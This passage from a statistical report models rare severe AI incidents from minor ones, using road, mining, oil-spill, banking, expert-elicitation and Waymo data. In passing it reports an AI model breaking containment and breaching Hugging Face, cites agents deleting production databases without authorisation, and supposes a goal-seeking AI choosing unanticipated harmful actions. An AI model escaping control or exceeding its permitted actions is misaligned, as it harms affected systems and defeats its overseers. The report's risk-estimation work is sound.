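Pooling across severity levels may not be why the joint model predicted fatal crashes better. The estimated correlations between the fatal effect and the others were only 0.02 to 0.04, so together the other levels could account for only about 0.24% of its variance. The joint model also differed from the separate ones in other ways. For example, Ma and colleagues fitted it with Bayesian methods and priors, but fitted the separate Poisson models by maximum likelihood, which uses no priors.

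### Why the correlations differed so much

Fatal crashes correlated strongly with serious-injury crashes in Pennsylvania but hardly at all with any other severity level in Washington. One likely reason is that the Washington data had only 16 fatal crashes across 7,773 road segments, with no more than one on any segment. Ma and colleagues used a prior centred on zero correlation, and so few fatal crashes could shift the estimate only slightly. An estimate near zero may therefore mean that the data were uninformative, even with thousands of segments.

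The Washington model also included more features of the road, such as curves, gradients and speed limits. If a sharp curve causes both minor and severe crashes, its effect will show up as a correlation between severity levels in a model that leaves out curves. Including such features reduces the correlation that remains.

Some of these features affected minor and fatal crashes differently. Raising the speed limit from 50 to 60 miles per hour was associated with 29% more fatal crashes per mile driven, but 2% fewer crashes with property damage only. A gradient two percentage points steeper was associated with 24% more property-damage crashes and 12% fewer fatal ones. The figures for fatal crashes are rough, but the effect of speed is physically plausible because faster collisions do more harm. An analyst who looked only at minor crashes would have missed the increase in fatal crashes at the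 higher speed limit.

The highest correlation in the Washington data, 0.43, was between disabling-injury crashes and those with property damage only. Ma and colleagues suspected that unclear severity categories might partly explain this. If officers sometimes confuse two levels, a road segment with many crashes at one level will also seem to have more at the other. The error-prone severity labels in AI incident data could easily cause the same problem.

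### What made the correlation measurable in Leeds

The Leeds study had much more information about severe crashes. Gilardi and colleagues analysed 5,862 crashes on 3,661 segments of major road from 2011 to 2018. They measured exposure by multiplying each segment's length by its traffic, which they estimated from census data on commuting. More than 80% of the segments had no severe crash in those eight years, but several hundred could still have had at least one.

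The model separated differences that neighbouring road segments share from those particular to one segment. The correlation between slight and severe crashes was 0.8 to 0.9 for the shared differences and about 0.4 for the segment-specific ones. Slight crashes were therefore a good guide to which parts of the city were dangerous, but a weaker guide to which individual segments were.

The large number of segments made it possible to estimate these correlations. Suppose the true effects were known and their observed correlation was 0.4. The 95% interval would run from 0.37 to 0.43 with 3,661 segments, but from −0.31 to 0.82 with ten. With only ten, an analyst could not tell whether segments with more slight crashes also tended to have more severe ones. Real intervals are wider in both cases because the effects themselves have to be estimated.

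### Offshore blowouts and oil spills

Oil companies and their regulators have a problem more like that of AI, because the worst accidents are very rare and do most of the damage. According to an article in Resources, written after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, spills larger than 1,000 barrels make up 0.05% of all spills but account for nearly 80% of the oil spilled. The average spill above that size is therefore about 8,000 times as large as the average spill below it. In *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, Cooke, Ross and Stern (2011) discussed how regulators could use precursors to deal with such accidents when the historical record contains so few.

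A precursor is an event that could have led to an accident but did not. A blowout is an uncontrolled flow of oil or gas from a well. Its typical precursors include "kicks", in which fluid from the surrounding rock pushes into the well, and failures of the blowout preventer, a set of valves that can seal the well in an emergency.

Khakzad and colleagues, whose hierarchical model links near-accidents to blowouts, report in their abstract that it outperformed "conventional approaches". They do not specify there which approaches these were or how they measured performance. They say a new method is needed because conventional statistics work poorly with scarce data. But a method can make better use of scarce data without forecasting the true rate of blowouts any more accurately.

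Yang, Khan and Lye (2013), in *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, estimated how often major oil spills occur, using Deepwater Horizon as a case study. They compared a hierarchical model with a conventional Bayesian one and preferred the hierarchical model because it drew on indirect data, allowed for differences between data sources and responded more strongly to changes in precursor data.

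None of these advantages shows that the model is more accurate. A model that responds more strongly to precursors is useful if kicks increase because wells have become more dangerous, but its estimates will be further off if operators have only started to report more kicks. A case study of one disaster cannot show which model is more accurate either, because a single spill is consistent with very different rates.

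*Risk assessment of rare events* (Yang, Khan and colleagues, 2015) later extended the approach to estimate the size of the harm. It used information theory to find the most informative precursor of an offshore blowout, then estimated the blowout's consequences from that precursor. This would be attractive for AI, where the harm from a catastrophe is as uncertain as its rate. But it requires an even stronger assumption, that we can judge how bad a disaster would have been from an event that stopped short of one.

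### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known claim about minor and severe accidents comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of workplace safety. In the 1930s, he concluded from about 50,000 incidents that there were 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. Safety managers often draw these ratios as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

Even if these numbers are right, they don't support the assumption that escalation is equally likely at every step. Of the 330 incidents, 30 (one in 11) caused an injury, and one of those 30 injuries was major. An analyst who applied the first ratio to the second step would expect almost three times as many major injuries as Heinrich reported.

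*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) reviews the long dispute over the theory. Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check his ratio. Several later studies also found a regular ratio between severity levels, but a study of healthcare by Taxis and colleagues did not. Every set of counts has some ratio, so a forecaster needs to know whether the ratio stays the same when the number of minor incidents changes.

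The ratio of minor to severe accidents will tend to stay the same if both have the same causes. Many safety managers assume they do, in which case a company that fixes the causes of its minor accidents will also prevent deaths. The safety researcher Fred Manuele rejected this argument, saying that fatal accidents often happen without any warning from lesser ones. According to Yorio and Moore, studies of accident causes have conflicting results. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that accidents of different severity had distinct causes, while Wright and van der Schaaf found that causes were consistent across severity levels.

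Critics can also argue from trends over time. The Safety Mag, a trade publication, reported that minor injuries had fallen steadily in recent years while serious injuries had stayed level. The research came from a safety consultancy that was recommending a different approach to prevention, so the consultancy had a commercial interest in the result. But if the trend is real, a model that assumed a fixed ratio of minor to serious injuries would have wrongly predicted a fall in serious injuries.

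### Deaths in American mines

Yorio and Moore tested the theory on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 by examining whether the number of lesser incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. The table gives odds ratios, the factors by which the odds of a death change with each additional incident in the previous year.

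| Incident in the previous year | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every type of incident predicted deaths when considered alone. Most of the effect disappeared when Yorio and Moore controlled for mine size, because larger mines have more total hours of work and so more accidents of every kind. Mines that had a death averaged 5.48 injuries with lost or restricted days in the year before it, against 0.53 for other mines, a tenfold difference. Per 200,000 hours worked, the averages were 3.62 and 1.70, about a twofold difference.

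In *Heinrich Revisited*, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) used the same data to defend the use of the triangle in mining. They noted that near misses and disabling injuries remained significant after the adjustment for hours worked. They also argued that this adjustment may hide part of the real effect of lesser injuries, because hours and injuries rise together. They therefore treated the adjusted and unadjusted results as lower and upper bounds.

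A mining company that wants to know where the next death is most likely can use the raw counts, since a large mine is a sensible place to look. A model of incident rates already accounts for exposure, so minor incidents help it only if they add information beyond exposure. In the mines, they added very little for the two most common types of injury.

Moore and colleagues also calculated from the unadjusted results that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one disabling injury. They added the 8% increases together, but odds ratios multiply. Since 1.08 to the power of 25 is about 6.8, roughly 25 near misses would be enough. With the adjusted figures, it would take about 16.

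The shape of the triangle also depended on how Yorio and Moore defined severity. The effects declined steadily from most to least severe when they grouped mines by total working days lost to injury, but not when they used the official categories. After adjustment for hours, mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.69 times the odds of a death in the next year compared with mines that lost none. But Yorio and Moore chose this grouping after trying several, so the result needs to be tested on new data.

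### Different causes of minor injuries and deaths

Moore and colleagues' breakdown of causes helps explain why the common injuries predicted so little. The percentages below are shares of each column's incidents, and a dash means the cause was not among the ten most common.

| Cause | Deaths | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 28.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
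| Machinery | 18.8% | 11.3% | – |
| Dust explosion | 9.3% | – | 3.9% |
| Roof fall | 8.8% | 3.4% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | – | 33.7% | – |

Handling material caused a third of the injuries with lost or restricted days, but at most 1.3% of the deaths. If mines had prevented all the handling injuries, injuries with lost or restricted days would have fallen by a third and deaths would hardly have changed. This could produce the pattern that critics of Heinrich describe, in which minor injuries decline and serious ones do not.

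An overall ratio hides these differences. Combining the percentages with the total counts gives about one death for every 45 lost-day injuries from powered haulage, but fewer than one for every 3,000 from handling material. A model with a separate escalation probability for each cause would give haulage injuries far more weight. It would also avoid a false sense of safety when the total drops because lifting injuries fall.

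The mines also reported unusually few near misses, only 22,140 against almost 149,000 non-fatal injuries, the reverse of Heinrich's triangle. When no one is hurt, American law requires mines to report only certain dangerous events, such as roof falls, fires and explosions. Many of these could have killed someone, which may be why near misses still predicted deaths after the adjustment when the common injuries did not. For AI, this favours collecting near misses that could plausibly have caused severe harm, even if they are rarer than everyday errors.

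### When pooling helps, and whether AI data qualify

Pooling across severity levels helped most where researchers had many comparable groups, a measure of exposure for each, and enough severe events to learn how the levels relate. The Leeds data met these conditions. The Washington data had plenty of groups but too few deaths, and the estimated correlations for fatal crashes were close to zero. The road studies also had a physical standard for severity. Even so, after police in England began to adopt new systems for classifying injuries in 2016, government statisticians had to adjust the records so that Gilardi and colleagues could compare different years.

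Most AI incident data fall well short of this. They rarely include a measure of exposure, their severity labels are unreliable, and the most severe tiers have few or no incidents. An analyst could not use them to tell whether products with higher rates of minor incidents also have higher rates of catastrophic ones.

Self-driving cars are the best candidate for a model like those in road safety, because companies report both miles and collisions. There are only a few companies, but an analyst could group the data by city or road type instead if mileage is available for each group. Severe crashes are still scarce. The Pennsylvania results suggest that crashes with serious injuries would be the most useful evidence about deaths, and that minor collisions would help less.

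It is harder to tell whether minor and severe AI incidents share causes. A chatbot's factual errors may be as poor a guide to whether it could help with a cyberattack as lifting injuries are to haulage deaths. Pooling is easier to justify within one type of failure, such as unauthorised actions by AI agents, where a deleted test file and a deleted production database could have the same cause. But splitting the data by failure type leaves even fewer severe incidents in each group, so the link between severity levels would have to be based largely on expert judgment.

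## How are expert judgments combined with incident counts?

When no severe incidents have been recorded, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. If the prior comes from experts, the result depends heavily on their estimates and on how much weight the analyst gives them.

### What to ask the experts

The most direct question to ask experts is how often severe incidents will happen. An expert might say once every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. That rate is easy to put into a model but hard to judge, because it covers every possible route to a severe incident.

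An analyst can instead ask an expert for an escalation probability, such as the chance that a moderate incident becomes severe, and multiply it by the rate of moderate incidents estimated from the counts. The invented record from the earlier sections has two moderate incidents a year, so an expert who says 5% implies 0.1 severe incidents a year. If the same expert also estimated the severe rate at 0.05 a year, the two answers differ by a factor of two, which is worth discussing with the expert. The analyst shouldn't enter both answers as independent evidence, because they come from the same knowledge.

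Experts can also judge how strongly minor and severe incidents are linked. Few people have an intuition for the correlation between two random effects, so it helps to ask a more concrete question, such as "If a product has twice the typical rate of minor incidents, how many times the typical rate of severe incidents is it likely to have?" If the effects in both tiers vary equally, the answer is 2 to the power of the correlation, so "about 1.4 times" implies a correlation of about 0.5.

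Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, set priors from ratings of an AI system's datasets, hardware and models. These priors describe hidden levels of risk rather than incidents per year, so an analyst would first need to learn how the ratings relate to actual incidents.

### Turning a range into a prior

A gamma distribution has two parameters, so two statements from an expert are enough to determine it. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) gives an example from banking that starts with an average of 0.5 losses a year and a two-in-three chance that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. The gamma distribution that fits these figures has a shape of 3.4 and a rate of 6.8 years. Under the gamma-Poisson formula, this prior has the same weight as a record of 3.4 losses in 6.8 years.

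Analysts usually represent an expert's judgment of an escalation probability with a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that between 0.9% and 11.6% of moderate incidents become severe, with a 5% chance that the true share is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. Beta(2, 38) fits this range. It has a mean of 5% and carries the same weight as data on 40 earlier incidents, two of which escalated.

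Converting an expert's range into an equivalent number of observed incidents is a useful check on the expert. Someone who gives a narrow range may not realise that it implies as much evidence as hundreds of observed incidents. If the expert has seen only a handful and has no other basis for the figure, the range should be wider.

### Two priors with the same average

Suppose two experts both expect 0.05 severe incidents a year on average, but one is much more confident. The table shows how five years of data update each expert's prior.

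| | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and rate | 0.5 and 10 years | 5 and 100 years |
| Central 90% range, per year | 0.0002 to 0.19 | 0.020 to 0.092 |
| Mean before any data | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean after no event in five years | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| Mean after one event in five years | 0.10 | 0.057 |

A single event doubles the estimate under the weak prior but raises it by only 14% under the strong one. The choice of prior also affects decisions, such as those of the regulator in the opening section, who tolerated at most 0.05 catastrophes a year. After five years without an event, the chance that the true rate exceeds this limit is 22% under the weak prior and 40% under the strong one. After one event, the chance is 68% under the weak prior and 57% under the strong one.

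Five years without a severe incident had a probability of 82% under the weak prior and 78% under the strong one, so the record is little help in judging which expert's confidence was justified. The analyst has to ask what that confidence is based on. Nobody has watched today's AI systems for a century, so a prior worth 100 years of observation would need some other basis, such as long records from a closely comparable technology.

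Analysts sometimes choose the weight of expert opinion directly. Shevchenko and Wüthrich describe banks that average two estimates of a loss rate using a weight picked by an expert. The OWASP ranking similarly used a fixed blend of votes and incident data. Under the two priors here, the weight on the incident counts would instead grow with more years of data. Between five and 50 years, it would rise from 33% to 83% with the weak prior and from 5% to 33% with the strong one.

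### A bank model with three sources

A bank can estimate its losses from other banks' records, its own records and its experts' opinions. Shevchenko and Wüthrich's method combined two of these sources at a time, whereas Lambrigger and colleagues combine all three. They use industry-wide data to set the prior, then treat the bank's own losses and its experts' opinions as evidence about the bank's true rate of losses.

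Treating an expert's opinion as evidence requires a model of how experts make mistakes. Lambrigger and colleagues treat each estimate as a random draw from a gamma distribution whose mean is the true rate, r. This assumes that experts are right on average. The parameter ξ describes their accuracy. Their typical relative error is 1/√ξ, or about 50% when ξ = 4.

Suppose M experts give estimates that average g, and the bank has n losses in T years. Leaving out constants, the three sources contribute

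industry prior: r^(a−1) × exp(−br)

the bank's losses: r^n × exp(−Tr)

expert opinions: r^(−Mξ) × exp(−Mξg/r)

Multiplying them gives the posterior:

p(r) ∝ r^(a−1+n−Mξ) × exp(−(b+T)r − Mξg/r)

This is a generalised inverse Gaussian distribution. The term with 1/r comes only from the experts' estimates, and it stops the estimated rate from drifting towards zero during quiet years. If the true rate were almost zero, those estimates would all be far too high, which is very unlikely under the model. Each new year of data changes only n and T, so the update is as easy as with a gamma prior.

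In their numerical example, Lambrigger and colleagues add an expert to the bank that Shevchenko and Wüthrich simulated, whose true rate was 0.6 losses a year. With the industry prior described above and ξ = 4, they try an expert who says 0.7 and one who says 0.4, which is too optimistic. Their formula gives these estimates:

| Information used | At the start | After four years (no losses) | After 15 years (ten losses) |
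|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's losses only | – | 0 | 0.67 |
| Industry prior and losses | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| The same, plus an expert who says 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| The same, plus an expert who says 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

After four years, even the optimistic expert improves the estimate, because 0.4 is closer to the truth than the 0.32 that the other two sources give. By year 15, the same expert makes the estimate slightly worse. Lambrigger and colleagues conclude that their method is more stable than the alternatives when data are scarce. But the example is a single simulated record with an unusually quiet start, which favours any source that raises the estimate.

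### How many events is an expert worth?

The model gives experts a lot of influence when events are rare. An expert with ξ = 4 carries about as much weight as four observed events, because a Poisson count of four has the same relative error, about 50%. Observing four events would take about seven years in the bank example and 80 years for severe AI incidents at a rate of 0.05 a year. Nine such experts would therefore outweigh 700 years of data on severe AI incidents.

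This happens because the model assumes that an expert's relative error is the same for common and rare events. For events that have never happened, it's hard to see why anyone's estimate would be accurate to within 50%. An analyst who uses this model for AI should probably set ξ well below 1.

Lambrigger and colleagues suggest estimating ξ from how closely the experts agree, by dividing the mean of their estimates by the standard deviation and squaring the result. If three experts put the severe rate at 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 a year, ξ is 25, and their estimates together count as much as 75 observed events, or 1,500 years of records at the mean rate. But the experts may agree only because they have all read the same report, in which case this method gives their estimates too much weight.

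Lambrigger and colleagues acknowledge that experts' errors are usually correlated, so adding more experts never removes all the uncertainty. If each pair of experts has a correlation of ρ, then M experts are worth

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts are worth 1.8 and even a thousand are worth no more than two.

### When the experts have already read the incident reports

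Multiplying the evidence from losses by the evidence from experts is valid only if the experts' opinions are independent of the losses, given the true rate. Lambrigger and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when experts give their opinions without regard to the data. If the experts have already taken the incidents into account, the analyst counts the same evidence twice.

Suppose an expert starts with the weak prior above, learns of one severe incident in the past five years, and correctly updates to a mean of 0.10 a year. The expert's view is now equivalent to 1.5 events in 15 years. An analyst who uses this as the prior and counts the same five years again gets 2.5/20, or 0.125. If those years had no severe incidents, the same mistake would lower the estimate from the correct 0.033 to 0.025. Double counting exaggerates the effect of those five years in either case and makes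 the estimate look more certain than it is.

AI experts almost always hear about major incidents. In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentioned that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached Hugging Face, an AI platform. An expert asked about loss of control the following month would probably have had this case in mind. If the analyst's data also include the case, it affects the estimate twice, through the expert's judgment and through the incident count.

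The simplest solution is a cut-off date. The experts may use everything they know up to the day of the survey, and the analyst then updates their prior only with later incidents. This leaves very little data at first, but the experts' prior already reflects the older data.

An analyst can also try to remove the known incidents from the expert's answer. For example, if the answer is equivalent to 1.5 events in 15 years and already includes one known event in five years, subtracting the known data leaves the original prior of 0.5 events in 10 years. This works only if the expert updated correctly and can say which incidents influenced the answer, and people rarely update so precisely. It may be easier to ask the expert about an escalation step for which there are no data, because less evidence can then be counted twice.

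Shevchenko and Wüthrich also let experts adjust the current estimate at any time, for example after a bank introduces a new control. In AI, experts might adjust it after the introduction of a new safeguard or a much more capable model. The adjustment should reflect only this new information, because the estimate already accounts for past losses.

### Disagreement about AI-assisted malware

The organisation SaferAI has led two studies of how experts estimate AI risks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts for an escalation probability, in this case the chance that criminals who have already got into a large company through targeted phishing emails succeed in developing and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put it at 25% for criminals without help from a language model.

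The experts estimated how much this figure would rise if the criminals had a model that could solve a particular hacking exercise. They did this for five exercises of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a test of AI systems' cybersecurity skills. They discussed each estimate in one of two groups and then revised it, but did not have to reach a consensus.

Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. For the fourth exercise, this left five people:

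| | First estimates | Final estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were too tidy to be much of a guide to real attacks, in which many problems are connected.

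The researchers averaged the estimates and reported a wide confidence interval. The average of the five final estimates is 48%, at least seven points from any estimate an expert gave, so a prior tightly centred on it would represent nobody's view. Group B's two members agreed exactly, so if the study had included only them, the rule that estimates ξ from agreement would have given them infinite weight.

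The order of the questions may also have affected the estimates. Some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because they knew the exercises were getting harder.

### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Later that year, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a method that preserves such disagreements. It modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, multiplying for each the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Nine experts estimated how AI would change these inputs for one of these kinds, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For every input, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

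The researchers turned each answer into a distribution. They used beta distributions for probabilities and PERT distributions for quantities such as the number of attackers. A PERT distribution has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and its mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

People who give a best guess tend to report the most likely value rather than the mean. If an expert thinks two attacks a year are most likely but anything from one to 15 is possible, the mean is four, twice the best guess. Multiplying best guesses along a chain therefore understates the expected harm, as multiplying medians does.

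Murray and colleagues combined the experts' judgments by running a simulation that picks one expert at random in each round and uses that person's distributions for every input. Suppose one expert expects 10 attempts a year with a 1% chance of success, and another expects 100 attempts with a 10% chance. The first implies 0.1 successful attacks a year and the second implies 10. The simulation's results include both estimates, and their average is 5.05. If the analyst averaged the inputs first, the result would be 55 × 5.5%, or about 3, and it would not show that the experts disagreed by a factor of 100.

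The study also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts. Some seem to have been much better than others at expressing uncertainty, although the group's average could itself be wrong. In one case, an expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, even though the question was about how much AI would help attackers.

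Nine people could not estimate the thousands of inputs for all nine models, so the researchers also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play the role of five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed from the human ones by more than a factor of ten.

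The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because they were all the same model with different instructions and probably shared many errors. In some cases, they predicted less risk from a more capable AI system, which makes little sense if attackers can choose whether to use it.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Both studies show how to build a prior from expert judgments, but neither updates it with counts of AI-assisted attacks. That update would need a cut-off date so that incidents already reflected in the experts' judgments are not counted twice.

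### Forecasts at several levels of severity

Some surveys cover more than one level of harm, so they are useful for a model with severity tiers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the expert survey behind MIT FutureTech's severity scale. According to Axios, 272 experts assessed 24 risks for 2025 to 2030. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* gives their probabilities for each risk at five severity levels. For 18 of the risks, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if current trends continue.

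To use such a forecast as a prior, the analyst must convert its probability into a rate. With a constant rate of r events per year, the chance of at least one event in five years is 1 − exp(−5r). A 10% chance gives r = 0.021, or about one event every 47 years.

A single probability from experts doesn't determine how strong the prior should be. A gamma prior with a shape of 0.5 and a rate of 21 years gives a 10% chance of an event in five years, and so does one with a shape of 5 and a rate of 235 years. If one catastrophe happened in those five years, the estimated yearly rate would be about 0.057 under the first prior and 0.025 under the second. To choose between them, the analyst could ask the experts how much one catastrophe would change their forecast.

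The analyst also cannot simply add up the probabilities of the 18 risks. With a 10% chance for each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same event. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warn that the categories overlap and should not be combined into one figure. A model with one severe tier needs that combined figure, so its builder would have to ask experts for it separately.

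Forecasts of both smaller and larger events can also provide an escalation probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public considered both a smaller AI harm event and a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Suppose a forecaster gives the smaller event a 60% chance within ten years and the larger one 10%. These chances correspond to 0.092 and 0.011 events a year, so the escalation probability is about 11%. Dividing 10% by 60% gives 17%, which is too high because 60% is the chance of at least one smaller event, and several could occur in the same decade.

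Estimates for different severity levels also have to be consistent. Users of the prediction market Manifold at one point gave a 55% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance that one would kill at least 10,000. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. An analyst who used both figures would get an escalation probability above 100%.

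Even consistent forecasts may contain very little information. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users estimated the probability that an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill most of it. The median answer was 50%, but a quarter of forecasters said 15% or less and another quarter said 87.5% or more. If an analyst uses this spread of opinion as the prior, all the forecasts together carry only about as much weight as one observed incident, because the spread has almost the same quartiles as a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution.

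### Harms that nobody has imagined

Both incident counts and experts may leave out kinds of harm that have never occurred. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Lucretius problem, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for the belief that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen. The paper divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of. A model based on past incidents covers only the first group.

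The escalation chain has a separate rate, h, for severe events that have no minor version. Incident counts provide little information about h, and an expert asked for a single total for severe events may think only of familiar cases.

Carpenter and colleagues propose moving catastrophes out of the unimagined group one at a time. One team writes a detailed scenario, and insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The organisers add the result to the total, publish it and start again with a new scenario. American terrorism insurance already uses something similar. In one exercise, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, which has never happened.

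The estimated yearly loss from all known catastrophes is then

sum of (observed rate × average loss) + sum of (imagined rate × estimated loss)

Suppose the underwriters think that a scenario will happen once every 50 years and cost $10 billion. The scenario then adds $200 million a year to the expected loss. If an analyst who does no such exercise has a 30% chance of thinking of the scenario anyway, the analyst's estimate is too low by an average of $140 million a year (70% of $200 million).

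This calculation assumes that the underwriters are right, so it can't test their estimates. Carpenter and colleagues admit that an estimate for an event that has not happened can't be checked against reality. They allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these average out to zero. If underwriters systematically exaggerate dramatic scenarios, each new scenario of this kind adds to the error in the total.

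Carpenter and colleagues take this risk seriously, because an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a useful technology. Their main safeguard is to keep the writers and the underwriters separate, so that the underwriters can judge a frightening scenario with some scepticism. In the model, this works only if the underwriters become more sceptical the more a scenario's size is exaggerated, and no experiment has tested whether they do.

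The scenarios must also not overlap if the analyst is going to add them up. Underwriters can estimate the damage from a bomb at a particular crossroads at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday, but that exact event has almost no chance of happening, so the probability has to apply to a broader class of similar attacks. Two scenarios may then belong to the same class, and adding both would count that class twice.

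The strength of the combined prior depends on whether the underwriters' errors are related. Suppose ten scenarios don't overlap, and each has a gamma prior with a shape of 0.5 and a rate of 100 years, for an average of 0.005 events a year. If the errors are independent, the prior for the total frequency has a shape of 5 and a rate of 100 years, which is the strong prior from the earlier example. If the underwriters overestimate or underestimate every scenario by the same factor, it has a shape of 0.5 and a rate of 10 years, which is the weak prior. The weak prior is the safer choice because the same underwriters would probably assess all ten scenarios.

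Writers may also keep returning to familiar or dramatic stories, so a hundred scenarios could still miss an important kind of harm. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system with harmful goals might deliberately choose an action people had not prepared for, so some scenarios should stay secret. They also warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not covered. An analyst can reserve part of h for harms that nobody has imagined, but cannot determine how large that part should be from the counts or the underwriters' judgments.

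## How much does the answer change with the assumed link?

In an invented record with five severity tiers, four reasonable links between tiers give estimates for the top tier that differ by a factor of 21, and the counts provide little basis for choosing among the links. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in Waymo's crash record, where the most severe tier contains a few events, so an analyst can compare a prediction with what happened.

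### Predicting Waymo's serious crashes from its injury crashes

Waymo (2026) announced in September that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It gives each difference as a number and a percentage, so we can calculate the counts. For example, 841 fewer injury crashes is a reduction of 82.12%, so the human benchmark is 841/0.8212, or 1,024, and Waymo had 183.

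| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Among the human drivers, 58 of 1,024 injury crashes (5.7%) were serious. The simplest link assumes the same share for Waymo, which predicts about ten serious crashes, but Waymo had three. If the expected number were ten, three or fewer would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The previous release, which covers Waymo's 220.6 million miles through March, gives almost the same result. The human share was 5.8%, which predicts nine serious crashes among Waymo's 156 injury crashes, and Waymo again had three.

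The share of human drivers' injury crashes that are serious depends on an adjustment for crashes not reported to the police. The US road-safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for this, but it doesn't adjust the human figure for serious crashes. Without the adjustment, the benchmark has 696 injury crashes (1,024 × 0.68). The serious share rises to 8.3% and the predicted number of serious crashes to 15, five times the number observed.

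The human share depends on how many serious crashes the police miss. If they record nearly all of them, 5.7% is about right. If they miss 32% of serious crashes too, the true share is 8.3%. Waymo's own share is 3/183, or 1.6%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 4.7%. Even with only three events, both human shares are above that interval, so either one predicts too many serious crashes for Waymo.

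### The same ratio works for airbags

Human drivers had 437 airbag crashes for every 1,024 injury crashes. The same ratio predicts 78 airbag crashes for Waymo, which had 80. An analyst who tested the human ratio on airbag crashes would have found it accurate, but using it to predict serious injuries would have given an answer wrong by a factor of more than three.

The close match is partly luck. Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, the prediction would be 115. The match is also weaker when the comparison accounts for crash type. For the five types with published figures for both outcomes, such as intersection and rear-end crashes, the human ratio for each type gives a total prediction of 57 airbag crashes, while Waymo had 68.

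The prediction also depends on which lesser outcome the analyst starts from. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used a broader outcome, crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, and found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer of them. If serious crashes fell by the same percentage as the chosen outcome, the 58 in the human benchmark would fall as follows.

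| Starting point | Reduction for Waymo | Predicted serious crashes (three occurred) |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes | 68% | 19 |
| Any injury | 82% | 10 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 11 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 95% | 3 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger studied an earlier period and the last row leaves out Atlanta. But the broadest category gives the worst prediction, and the only accurate prediction comes from airbag deployments in Waymo's own cars. That may be because a crash violent enough to set off the car's own airbags resembles a serious crash. Or it may be a coincidence, since someone who tries four predictors on three events has a fair chance of finding one that fits. Before the serious crashes happened, an analyst would have had no basis in the data for preferring the last row.

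### Why the human ratio does not carry over

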